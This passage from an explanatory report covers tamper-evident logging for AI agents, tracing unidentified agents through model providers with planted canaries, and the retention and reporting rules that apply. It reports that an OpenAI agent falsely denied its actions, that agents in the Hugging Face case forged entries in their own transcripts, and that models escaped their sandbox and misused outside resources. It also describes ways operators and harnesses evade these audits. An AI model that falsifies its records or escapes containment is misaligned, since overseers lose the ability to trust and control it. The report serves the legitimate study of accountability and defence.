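An operator can make any later change to an agent's log detectable, but this does not make the log true or complete. Suppose the booking agency caused the mistake in the flight example. Its agent received an order for economy, ordered business class from the airline and took the payment. When the traveller complains, the agency has a reason to change the first entry from "economy" to "business". If the log is an ordinary file, the agency's staff can make that change.

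### Chaining and signing the entries

A hash chain makes such a change detectable. The logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so each hash depends on everything before it. For example, the toy hash used earlier to explain signatures adds up the letters of a word, from a = 1 to z = 26, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. To make a chain, the software also adds the previous hash to the sum before dividing.

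| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| First: "economy", later changed to "business" | 24 | 9 |
| Second: "business" | 0 | 18 |
| Third: "paid" | 30 | 15 |

As before, "economy" gives 24. "Business" adds up to 108, and adding 24 gives 132, which leaves a remainder of 0. "Paid" adds up to 30, and adding 0 gives a final hash of 30. Changing the first entry changes every hash after it, so if the traveller's assistant had kept a copy of the final hash, it could tell that a log ending in 15 was not the original.

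If nobody outside the agency has a copy of that hash, the agency can recompute the whole chain, and the new version will look consistent. It can also remove the last entry without breaking a link, because nothing follows it.

If each entry is digitally signed, an intruder who can edit the file still can't forge entries without the secret key. But the agency can sign a false entry, and so can anyone who steals the key. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces one defence to the security researchers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. The software derives a new key after each entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who steals the current key can't forge earlier entries. The agency could still forge them if it had kept copies of the old keys.

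### Merkle trees and receipts

The agency therefore needs to regularly give its hashes to someone it doesn't control. With a simple chain, checking one old entry against the latest hash means working through every entry since. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes this much quicker.

Suppose the log has eight records. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. Someone who has record 3 and the root needs only three more hashes to check that the record belongs to the log: the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. They combine these with the hash of record 3, one at a time, and compare the result with the root.

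Doubling the number of records in a log adds only one hash to the proof that a given record belongs to it. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so the proof for a log of about a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The person checking the proof doesn't need to see any other record.

A transparency log is an append-only list of records built on such a tree, preferably run by an independent organisation. The agency submits a signed record, or just its hash, and gets back a receipt, a signed proof of the record's place in the tree. As the log grows, its keeper can provide a short proof that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. Certificate Transparency already does this on a large scale for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The IETF's general design for transparency logs is called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust).

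If the agency had registered the traveller's order on arrival, it could not later deny having recorded "economy". It also could not show the traveller one history and the airline another, as long as both checked the same log. The log's keeper might still show them different versions of the log, so Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that operators who need protection against this register records with several logs and check that the logs agree. An agency that runs its own append-only log gains much less protection because outsiders still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

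| Method | What it makes detectable | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log | Nothing | Anyone with access can edit it |
| Hash chain | Changes to entries covered by a hash that an outsider holds | The operator can rebuild the chain if no outsider holds a hash |
| Signatures | Entries by anyone without the key | The signer can lie, and a thief can sign |
| Merkle tree | The same changes as a chain, with a short proof for each record | The operator can replace the root if no outsider holds it |
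| Transparency log with receipts | Changes to registered records | The operator can register a false record or leave one out |

### Tampering detected and the cost

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a system with most of these layers and tests them one at a time. The tests edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated actions. Plain logging caught none of the changes. The hash chain caught every reordering, but it missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry, so it caught only nine of ten in each case. Adding a Merkle tree for every 100 entries made all the changes detectable.

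Neither the chain nor the tree could detect a fork, in which the operator makes a second log that shares its early entries with the first but then differs, because each version is consistent on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected all ten forks by publishing the hash for each batch of 100 entries on a public blockchain, which served as the outside witness. These perfect scores are expected mathematically for changes to entries already in the log, and they don't measure how often an action was never logged.

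The full system added about 48 millionths of a second to a typical action and stored 512 bytes per action, compared with 272 for a plain log. At assumed prices, publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain but $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Larger batches cost less but leave recent entries unprotected for longer. If an agent takes one action a second, someone who seizes control of its computer could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance whom to trust. Otherwise, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper.

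*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that recording with a hash chain took 93 times as long in tests as adding entries to a plain list, but the software still recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. A single call to an AI model usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the delay gives an operator little reason to object to a hash chain.

### Entries that nobody wrote

None of these methods can establish that a log is complete. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent takes two actions, both with valid permission, and the operator logs them. In the second, the agent also takes a third action without permission, and the operator leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes, signatures and receipts. An auditor who reads only the log can't tell which history happened,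 and so can't confirm that the agent had permission for everything it did.

Zhao applies this to an invented firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. An auditor can't test that statement until the firm says which emails it covers and what counts as approval. Zhao therefore narrows it to say that a person approved, in advance, each email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, and that each approval was for that recipient and that attachment. The auditor then compares the agent's log, the authorization server's records of permissions, and the mail gateway's records of deliveries.

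All three agree for one email. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no matching permission. If the server's records are complete, that email alone disproves the firm's claim.

A signed log can pass every cryptographic check and still list three emails when the gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. An auditor can't tell which of these happened without another record, such as one that identifies the program that sent the email. So one well-documented violation is enough to disprove a claim that an agent followed a rule, but confirming the claim takes independent evidence that would have shown any violation.

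### A second record, kept outside the agent's software

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same problem on working coding agents. An agent runs inside a program called a harness, which carries messages between the AI model and its tools and usually writes the log. The researchers examined 16 frameworks for building or running agents and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the harness.

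They then made one harness falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The log's hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because the harness had computed the hashes from the false entries.

A separate program caught all 28 by comparing the log with its own ledger, which recorded the messages passing between the harness and the model, the processes that started, and the files that changed. Anything missing from the log was an omission, and any log entry without a match in the ledger was an invention or an alteration. In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for this comparison before collecting 84 new logs, then made 66 changes to copies of them. The comparison found 64 of the changes and raised no false alarms on the originals.

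The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model asked for several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, requested a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Of its 28 logs in the harder test, 19 had this or a similar kind of gap, though nothing in them looked wrong.

Reading the log carefully is a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues showed people and AI models both original logs and copies with one subtle change. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

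A dishonest harness could give the model the same false information that it writes in the log, so that the ledger records it too. Dai and colleagues tried this by changing failed software tests into passes. The ledger still exposed all 11 false passes, because it had separately recorded whether each test program reported an error. They also gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to insert false entries. It did so by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and all 35 of these attempts worked. After a one-line repair, all 50 of its attempts in the next round failed.

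The ledger is no more trustworthy than the person who controls it, and an operator could rewrite both the ledger and the log. The model provider may also have a copy of the messages, and in this test its copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. The tests covered only five harnesses and tasks of up to seven minutes, so they don't show how well the comparison would work for an agent that runs for weeks and uses many companies' services.

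OpenAI has reported that one of its agents falsely denied what it had done. Investigators should therefore check an agent's account of its actions, and a log should keep such accounts separate from entries made by software the agent can't control. That separation would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where some agents worked out how to put false entries in their own transcripts.

### Attestation

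Attestation is signed evidence of what software produced a record and how that software was configured at the time. The IETF's framework for it is Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS).

Typically, a chip in the agency's server hashes the software as it starts and signs the hashes with a key that the software cannot read. A verifier compares the hashes with those of the approved version and issues a signed result, which the agency attaches to its records. If someone had replaced the booking software with a modified version, the hashes would not match.

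A transparency log can establish that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but modified software could have produced that record. An attested record may come from the right software and still disappear if nobody registered it in a log. Operators can use both together. Kühlewind and Birkholz use "attestation" more broadly, to include statements that an agent signs about itself, which are much weaker evidence.

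Attestation could make it harder to leave actions out of a log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest sending every tool call through an attested gateway, so an outsider could check that the recording software was running without trusting the operator. They have not built this, and it would fail if someone stole the attestation key or found a route around the gateway. Attestation would also miss faults in approved software. SWE-agent would have passed, because it was running exactly as released when it dropped the model's tool calls.

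### Separate records for the user, the agent and the service

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a way to combine these methods in the September 2026 version of the IETF draft that supplied the flight example. In their design, the user, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records. The service records the request as it arrived, rather than as the agent described it. The request carries a shared trace number so that an investigator can later match the three sets of records. A separate auditing service signs the records and registers the important ones with a transparency log.

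The draft proposes four types of record.

| Type | What it records | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, replies, approvals and refusals | The traveller asks for a cheap ticket |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it takes effect | The agency's agent orders a ticket from the airline |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and with what limits | The assistant allows the agency's agent to book |
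| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | The traveller approves booking as well as searching |

In the draft's own example of an action record, an agent creates a calendar event. A simplified version for the flight might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "order-2",
  "trace_id": "trip-71",
  "parent_id": "request-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T14:02:00Z",
  "type": "action",
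  "actor": "agency-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "traveller",
  "action": { "target": "airline", "operation": "book" },
  "delegation_chain": ["traveller", "assistant", "agency-agent"],
  "authorization": { "scope": ["book"] }
}
```

The "trace_id" links this record to the others from the same trip, and the "parent_id" points to the traveller's original request. The delegation chain here only lists names for tracing, and the signed proof of authority stays in the access token.

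This record would not settle the dispute, because it doesn't include the fare class. The calendar example, which Kühlewind and Birkholz present only as an illustration, likewise records the operation but not the event's title or time. Zhao finds a similar problem in a draft from the IETF's workload identity group, whose minimum list of fields includes the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. Either format would need to include the order's contents, or a hash of them if someone keeps the original.

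With those details, comparing the assistant's record with the airline's could point to the agency even if the agency had kept no log. But the agency could still claim that the assistant had asked for business class. A signed acknowledgement of the original order would rule out that claim.

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their design does not solve. A service may refuse to record what happened, all the parties may collude, and the model may not pursue the aims its user gave it. They also allow each agent's operator to store its own records instead of sending them to an independent store. This is simpler, but it brings back the need to trust the operator.

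### The AUDIT session

Turning this design into a standard would probably require a dedicated IETF working group. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) proposed a session to form one. The group would reuse OAuth, SCITT, RATS and other existing work, and the only entirely new part would be a common data model for the records. The IETF received Kühlewind's request on 22 May 2026 and declined it on 6 July. The public history of the request doesn't include a reason.

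The session went ahead at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November, and Flanagan lists it among several there that dealt with identifying agents. The agenda ruled out presentations of particular technical solutions. It set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, then ten minutes for questions to the participants. Such sessions test whether a new group has enough support, but the IETF's leadership decides whether to create it. The group would then have to agree on the formats.

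### Would the log hold up in court?

Drug laboratories and the Post Office scandal suggested four tests for a record: whether it covers every transfer, whether changes to it can be detected, whether someone independent keeps it, and whether the other side can examine the method.

Signed logs are most useful for detecting alterations. They can also help verify records exported from the operator's server. If the agency registered each record's hash when the record was made, a forensic examiner could check the exported file against the receipts, and the agency could have changed a record undetected only before registering it. The examiner would still need to document who handled the file afterwards.

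A customer may have only a screenshot of a receipt, so the receipt may have to survive rougher handling than a log file. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a QR-code receipt that remained readable in 97% of tests with screenshots and cropping. But the code relies on a secret key shared with whoever checks it, so the customer could not verify it without the operator's help.

A signed log isn't independent evidence if the operator controls everything that writes to it. A receipt from a transparency log doesn't change this, because the log's keeper saw only what the operator submitted. A ledger like the one in *Hearsay*, kept by another organisation, would be much stronger evidence.

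The other side also needs enough of the log to examine it. An operator could disclose three favourable records out of a thousand, each with a valid proof. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the entries have sequence numbers and unencrypted labels such as the tool's name. An opponent with access to these could see that other records existed and ask for them, but would still need the operator to provide the contents.

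A consistent format also makes relevant entries easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a harmful command in a simulated log and searched for the safety check on it. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured records returned just that one. They planned the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so an investigator on a real case would probably do less well.

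### Can a log show why an agent acted?

A log can show what an agent read before it acted, and sometimes how it explained its choice, but neither establishes what caused the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues include a field called "intent", which contains only the action the model proposed. They leave out the model's written reasoning because its format varies between models, it may contain private information, and some providers may forbid customers from recording it. Kühlewind and Birkholz would allow the log to include the reasoning when it is available.

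Recording an agent's reasoning would give investigators useful leads, but a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced it. Readers may also give such explanations too much weight. When the AI models in *Hearsay* cited evidence from a log, they overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of it had support beyond the agent's own words.

Records of what the agent read are easier to check. Suppose the agency's agent opened a web page with hidden text telling it to choose business class. If the log contains a hash of the page and someone has kept a copy, an investigator can confirm what the agent saw. They could run the same model many times with and without the hidden text and compare how often it chose business class. A large difference would be good evidence that the hidden text could have caused the mistake, though it wouldn't prove that it did.

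A log is no better at showing what people intended. If a court had to decide whether the agency meant to mislead customers, the instructions its staff gave the agent would matter more than the agent's explanation. A registered hash of those instructions would stop the agency from later producing a more innocent version.

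## Can an unidentified agent be traced through its model provider?

A signed log is useful only to an investigator who knows which operator to ask for it. Suppose an agent emails fake invoices to a company's customers and answers their questions, and nobody knows who runs it. The victims can see the emails but not the account behind them. If the agent uses a hosted AI model, the model provider has the account but can't tell which customer's sessions produced the emails. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the emails to the account with canaries, distinctive signals that the provider can look for in its logs.

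### Planting a signal and searching for it

An authorised investigator, such as a police fraud unit, begins by placing canaries where the agent will read them. With the invoice agent, the investigator can include them in a reply to one of its emails. If an agent doesn't accept messages, the investigator has to guess which web page or server it will visit next, plant the canaries there, and set an alert that records when the agent reads them. A wrong guess wastes the canaries but doesn't implicate anyone.

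The investigator then sends the provider the list of canaries and a short time window around when the agent read them, allowing for delays and inaccurate clocks. An investigator who doesn't know which provider the agent uses can ask several.

The provider searches only the sessions active in that window. It does this on its own systems, so the investigator doesn't see other customers' data. The search produces a ranked list of matching sessions, each linked to an account. The provider can warn account holders, suspend accounts, or pass the list on for further investigation.

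This method doesn't require operators to register their agents or identify themselves to every website. Unlike a watermark, a matching session also leads to a customer's account.

A match shows that a session read the marked content, not that it sent the invoices. Other agents may read a canary on a public web page, and a search engine may copy the canary into its results. An investigator can reduce this risk by giving each visitor a different canary, or by putting one in a private reply to the suspect.

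### Exact text or meaning

A lexical canary is an exact piece of text, such as a case number, a file name or a long random code. The provider can find it with an ordinary text search, and a long random code is extremely unlikely to appear in another session by chance. But the text is easily lost. A voice agent may mishear a case number, and an agent on a long task may replace earlier messages with a summary that omits the canary.

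A semantic canary is a feature of the content's meaning, style or structure. For example, the investigator's reply to the invoice agent might sound worried, or answer a question with another question. These features can survive a summary or a translation, but the provider needs a trained classifier to recognise them. They are also common, so a single match is not enough to identify the agent.

The protocol therefore uses a combination of features. The investigator starts with a list of possible features, secretly picks *k* of them at random, and works them into the content. The provider counts a session as a match if it finds at least *m* of the *k*. A list of 30 features with *k* = 5 gives 142,506 combinations.

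A higher *m* produces fewer false matches but makes the provider more likely to miss the right session. Suppose each feature occurs by chance in 10% of ordinary sessions, the classifier recognises 90% of the planted ones, and the features are independent. If the provider requires all five, only one ordinary session in 100,000 will match, but it will find the right session only 59% of the time. If it requires three, it will find the right session 99% of the time, but almost 1% of ordinary sessions will also match.

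### Tests in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, web pages and break-in exercises. For the conversations, they had a small AI model write 200,000 twelve-turn chats on everyday topics, then rewrite some of the user's messages to add features from a list of 30. The detector was a probe, a simple classifier run on the model's internal activity.

The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with added features such as the style of a charity or a local business. In the break-in exercises, an agent tried to find hidden flags on fifteen deliberately insecure websites. A small language classifier looked for the features in both settings.

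The table shows the results when they planted five semantic canaries.

| | Conversations | Web pages | Break-in exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches required out of five | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Marked sessions found | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| Marked sessions found after general rewording | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Marked sessions found after targeted rewriting | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |

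The first two rows of percentages may overstate how well the detectors work. In the web and break-in tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare examples of matched length. The classifier may have done better partly because it had more text to read. The false-match rate for the break-in exercises also comes from only 150 sessions, so a single session changes it by about 0.7 percentage points.

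None of the tests used a real provider's logs. Real customers' conversations vary much more than chats written by one small model, so the false-match rate in real logs could be higher or lower.

When nobody interfered, a text search for lexical canaries found every reference code in the conversations and every random code that the break-in agent had been shown. Ordinary web software lost some codes before they reached the model, particularly when it used AI to extract the main text of a page.

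### When the operator rewrites what the agent reads

An operator who expects canaries can alter incoming content before the model provider receives it. Rewording the content removes a lexical canary, so the protocol relies on semantic canaries against such an operator.

General rewording did little harm to the semantic canaries, except in conversations. Targeted rewriting by an operator who knew the full list of features, but not which five the investigator had chosen, did much more harm. The share of conversations found fell from 96.4% to 19.2%. Web pages remained detectable because they show their purpose in many places, such as headings, menus and body text, whereas a short message may show a feature only once.

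Planting more canaries in each conversation helps. With nine, the provider found 47% of rewritten conversations when it required four matches and 92% when it required two, though requiring fewer matches also produces more false matches.

Rewriting also hurts the operator, because the investigator chooses features that carry information the agent needs. In the test with nine canaries, targeted rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the conversations and made the messages about twice as long. In the break-in exercises, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% in one set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another, although both sets were small.

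An operator could instead discard anything that contains several features from the list. But the features are common in ordinary text, so strict settings also discarded 84% of unmarked conversations and 46% of unmarked web pages. An operator whose agent writes to thousands of strangers might accept that loss, but it would be a bigger obstacle for an agent that has to deal with one particular company.

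### A hundred false matches for one agent

Figures from Chocron and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many unrelated sessions a busy provider would wrongly match, though they don't calculate this themselves. At a strict setting for conversations, with nine canaries and six required matches, the provider found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of unmarked ones. If 50,000 sessions were active in the time window and one belonged to the agent, the search would produce about 100 false matches and have a 21% chance of missing the agent's session.

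A second test could make the list much shorter. The investigator would write to the agent again with a new random set of canaries, and the provider would keep only the sessions that matched both times.

| | One test | Two independent tests | Two tests, if a fifth of the false matches repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected false matches | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Chance of finding the right session | 79% | 62% | 62% |
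| Average share of matches that are right | 0.8% | 76% | 3% |

The middle column assumes that false matches in the two tests are independent. They may not be, because the cause of a false match can persist. A talkative, worried customer who uses many of the listed habits is likely to match a second set of canaries as well. The last column shows that even a modest overlap between the two tests' false matches removes most of the benefit of the second test.

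If the agent starts a new session for each email, the second test may reach a different session from the first. The provider would then have to compare accounts instead of sessions, and large customers' accounts are more likely to match by chance. An account with 1,000 sessions in each window would average two false matches per test, and would appear in both tests by chance about three times out of four.

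A better second test would use a different kind of evidence. The investigator could give the provider the text of an email the agent sent, and the provider could check whether any of the 100 sessions produced it. Lexical canaries are also worth including every time, because they take almost no effort to add and an operator who isn't expecting them may not remove them.

### How long do providers keep the logs?

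The provider can search for a canary only while it still has the content of the session. Under the main providers' published terms as of November 2026, that period is fairly short.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include customers' prompts and the model's responses, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs through either "Modified Abuse Monitoring" or zero data retention, which also turns off some other storage.

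Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep the content of conversations by default, but requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* instead gives the default as deletion within 30 days. An investigator therefore can't count on finding a conversation with one of Anthropic's other models, even a few days later.

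| Arrangement | Content of prompts and responses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not in those logs, with narrow exceptions |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models from version 5 | 30 days |
| Anthropic, other models | Not kept by default, or deleted within 30 days |
| Anthropic, sessions flagged by its safety systems | Up to 2 years |

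Even when a customer has a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic can keep flagged sessions and keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Those results might show that an account behaved suspiciously, but they would not contain the canary.

The company that hosts a model isn't always the one that developed it. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, any retained data stays in Amazon's cloud, so an investigator would need to ask Amazon or its customer for it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, kept prompts for up to 30 days, according to a Microsoft moderator's forum answer (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

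Thirty days is long enough for an investigator who plants a canary and asks about it the same week, but too short for a victim who learns of an attack after three months, as the Australian government did in the Medicare case.

Competition may shorten retention further. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day requirement with OpenAI's plan to offer its most advanced models without keeping customers' data. Under the plan described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems would look for misuse across related sessions, while the content stayed on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff would receive only a limited warning about flagged content and could not read it.

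A system like this could in principle search for canaries without revealing anyone's conversations, but OpenAI's announcement describes detecting misuse, not answering requests from outside investigators. A provider could also check each request for canaries as it arrived, without storing anything, but the investigator would have to share the canaries with the provider in advance.

### Resold access

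The account that a search finds may belong to a reseller, such as a relay. A relay receives a customer's request, forwards it to a model provider using the relay's own credentials, and returns the answer. People use relays to reach many models through one account, to save money, or to get access in countries where the provider doesn't sell.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source programs for running a relay. None tied each customer to a particular provider credential by default, and three spread a single customer's requests over several credentials. The provider might therefore see one agent's requests split across different accounts and mixed with those of other customers. Only the relay's records could show which customer sent which request.

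Reaching a relay need not end the search if the relay is an established company, because the provider could direct the investigator to that company, which has its own accounts to search. OpenRouter, one of the largest relays, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month. Sun and colleagues cite an outside estimate that it handled about 2% of the world's AI model use in May 2026. Providers' terms also usually allow a company to buy capacity and use it to serve its own customers, but they do not allow sharing out personal subscriptions.

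Many other relays are much harder to question. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

Some relays may not use the model they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 of the models offered by three services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers from 20 relays with those from the official services. The answers differed for seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. These differences don't prove that a relay swapped the model, since altered instructions or settings could also cause them. But if a relay does send the request to another company's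 model, the provider the customer thinks they are using will never receive the canary.

A relay can also change what an agent does. In Wu and colleagues' first round of tests, four relays returned instructions to use a tool even though the request had disabled tools. An investigator who traced a harmful action to a customer's agent would need to consider whether the relay had altered the model's reply.

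The unofficial market is clearly not small, but nobody has a reliable figure for its total size. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 relays selling access to American models, mostly to customers in China, at discounts of up to 97.8%. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a much lower number, "over 10,800", in its summary than in its headline. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants were selling access to Claude (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

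Resellers can offer the discounts partly because they don't always pay for what they sell. Willison (2026), in *26th July 2026*, summarises their methods as abusing free trials, routing requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, and sometimes using stolen credit cards. In the chatbot case, a canary search would lead to a company that had only failed to protect its chatbot.

### Stolen keys

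Stolen API keys cause the same problem without a reseller. Criminals are using them to pay for an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums, according to research by the security company Bitsight (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). A canary search would identify the key's owner, who is also a victim.

The search would still be useful, because the provider could cancel the key and stop the agent, at least until its operator found another key. The provider might also have the network address the requests came from. But treating the account holder as the culprit would be the same mistake as following the account names in the Hugging Face intrusion.

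### When the search finds nothing

Some agents have no outside model provider because their operators download a model and run it on their own computers. No other company then has a log of what the agent read. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol. This is the most serious limit, because the operators with the most to hide have the strongest reason to run the model themselves.

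An agent can also use models from several providers, perhaps one to summarise web pages and another to decide what to do. The first provider might find all the canaries but have no record of the harmful decision. The second might receive a summary with only two of the nine features left, too few to count as a match. Asking more providers also produces more false matches. In the earlier example, ten providers with 50,000 sessions each would return about 1,000 false matches.

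The protocol also depends on providers agreeing to search. A provider may refuse because it wants to protect its customers' privacy, because it is in a country whose authorities won't help, or because it runs the agent itself and searching would incriminate its own staff. If it refuses, the investigator needs a legal way to demand the account data.

If every provider searches honestly and finds nothing, the investigator still can't conclude that the operator runs its own model. The agent may never have read the canary, the agent's software may have removed the canary, or the provider may have deleted the log. The investigator can rule out the first explanation with an alert that confirms when the agent opened the content, and can check the third by asking each provider whether it still had the content of all its sessions from that period.

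## Who must keep the records, and who may see them?

A model provider that deletes an agent's sessions before an investigator asks for them usually breaks no law. As of December 2026, few rules require anyone to record what an AI agent did, and the logging rules in the EU's AI Act do not yet apply.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Systems that record events automatically | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
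| AI Act, Article 19 | The same makers | Keep logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use those systems | Keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office | Binding since August 2025 |
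| California's frontier AI law | The largest AI developers | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Binding since January 2026 |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Guidance on identifying and authorising agents | Voluntary |

### Logging under the AI Act

Articles 12, 19 and 26 cover only "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and AI built into products such as medical devices can also qualify. An agent that books flights would normally not count as high-risk.

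Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen job applications. A software company made the agent, using a model that a third company hosts. Under Article 12, the software company must design the agent to record events automatically. These include events that help people spot risks or substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Article 19 requires the software company to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the employer, as the appliedAI Institute explains.

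A company that only hosts the model has no duty under these three articles, and it could delete the record of what the agent read, which is needed for a canary search.

Six months would be long enough for a victim who learns of a breach after three months, as in the Medicare case. But other laws can override this minimum. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* mentions data protection law in particular, so a privacy rule could shorten the period.

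The AI Act sets few rules for what a log must contain. Article 12 lists specific items only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who checked each match. The article does not mention digital signatures or delegation chains, so a company could probably comply with an ordinary log that its own staff can edit. National authorities can demand the logs if they give reasons. A person harmed by an agent has no such right under these articles and would have to go through a regulator or a court.

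The logging rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Act's separate duty to mark AI-generated content still began in August 2026.

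### Who has to hear about an incident?

An operator that discovers a serious incident with a high-risk system will have to tell the maker first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the operator can't reach the maker, it takes over the maker's reporting duties, according to the appliedAI Institute. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents under Article 55, though it is unclear how far this covers models they are still testing internally. None of these duties requires a company to tell the victim.

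California's frontier AI law has a similar gap. The largest developers must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, but they don't have to tell the public (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

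The Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished. By July 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers had no duty to disclose such escapes, so their silence is only weak evidence that none occurred.

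New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour reporting limit and is due to take effect in January 2027. The main federal hacking law punishes unauthorised access but doesn't require an agent's operator to keep logs or warn anyone. Data breach laws usually place the duty on the breached organisation. They would require Hugging Face to warn its users but wouldn't help it find out whose agents had broken in.

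NIST, the US standards agency, is working on agent identity, but private companies don't have to follow its guidance unless a contract or rule requires it. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how organisations could identify agents, limit their authority and audit their actions. In *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's blog, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation.

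### California's suit against OpenAI

California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about how safe the tests were. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

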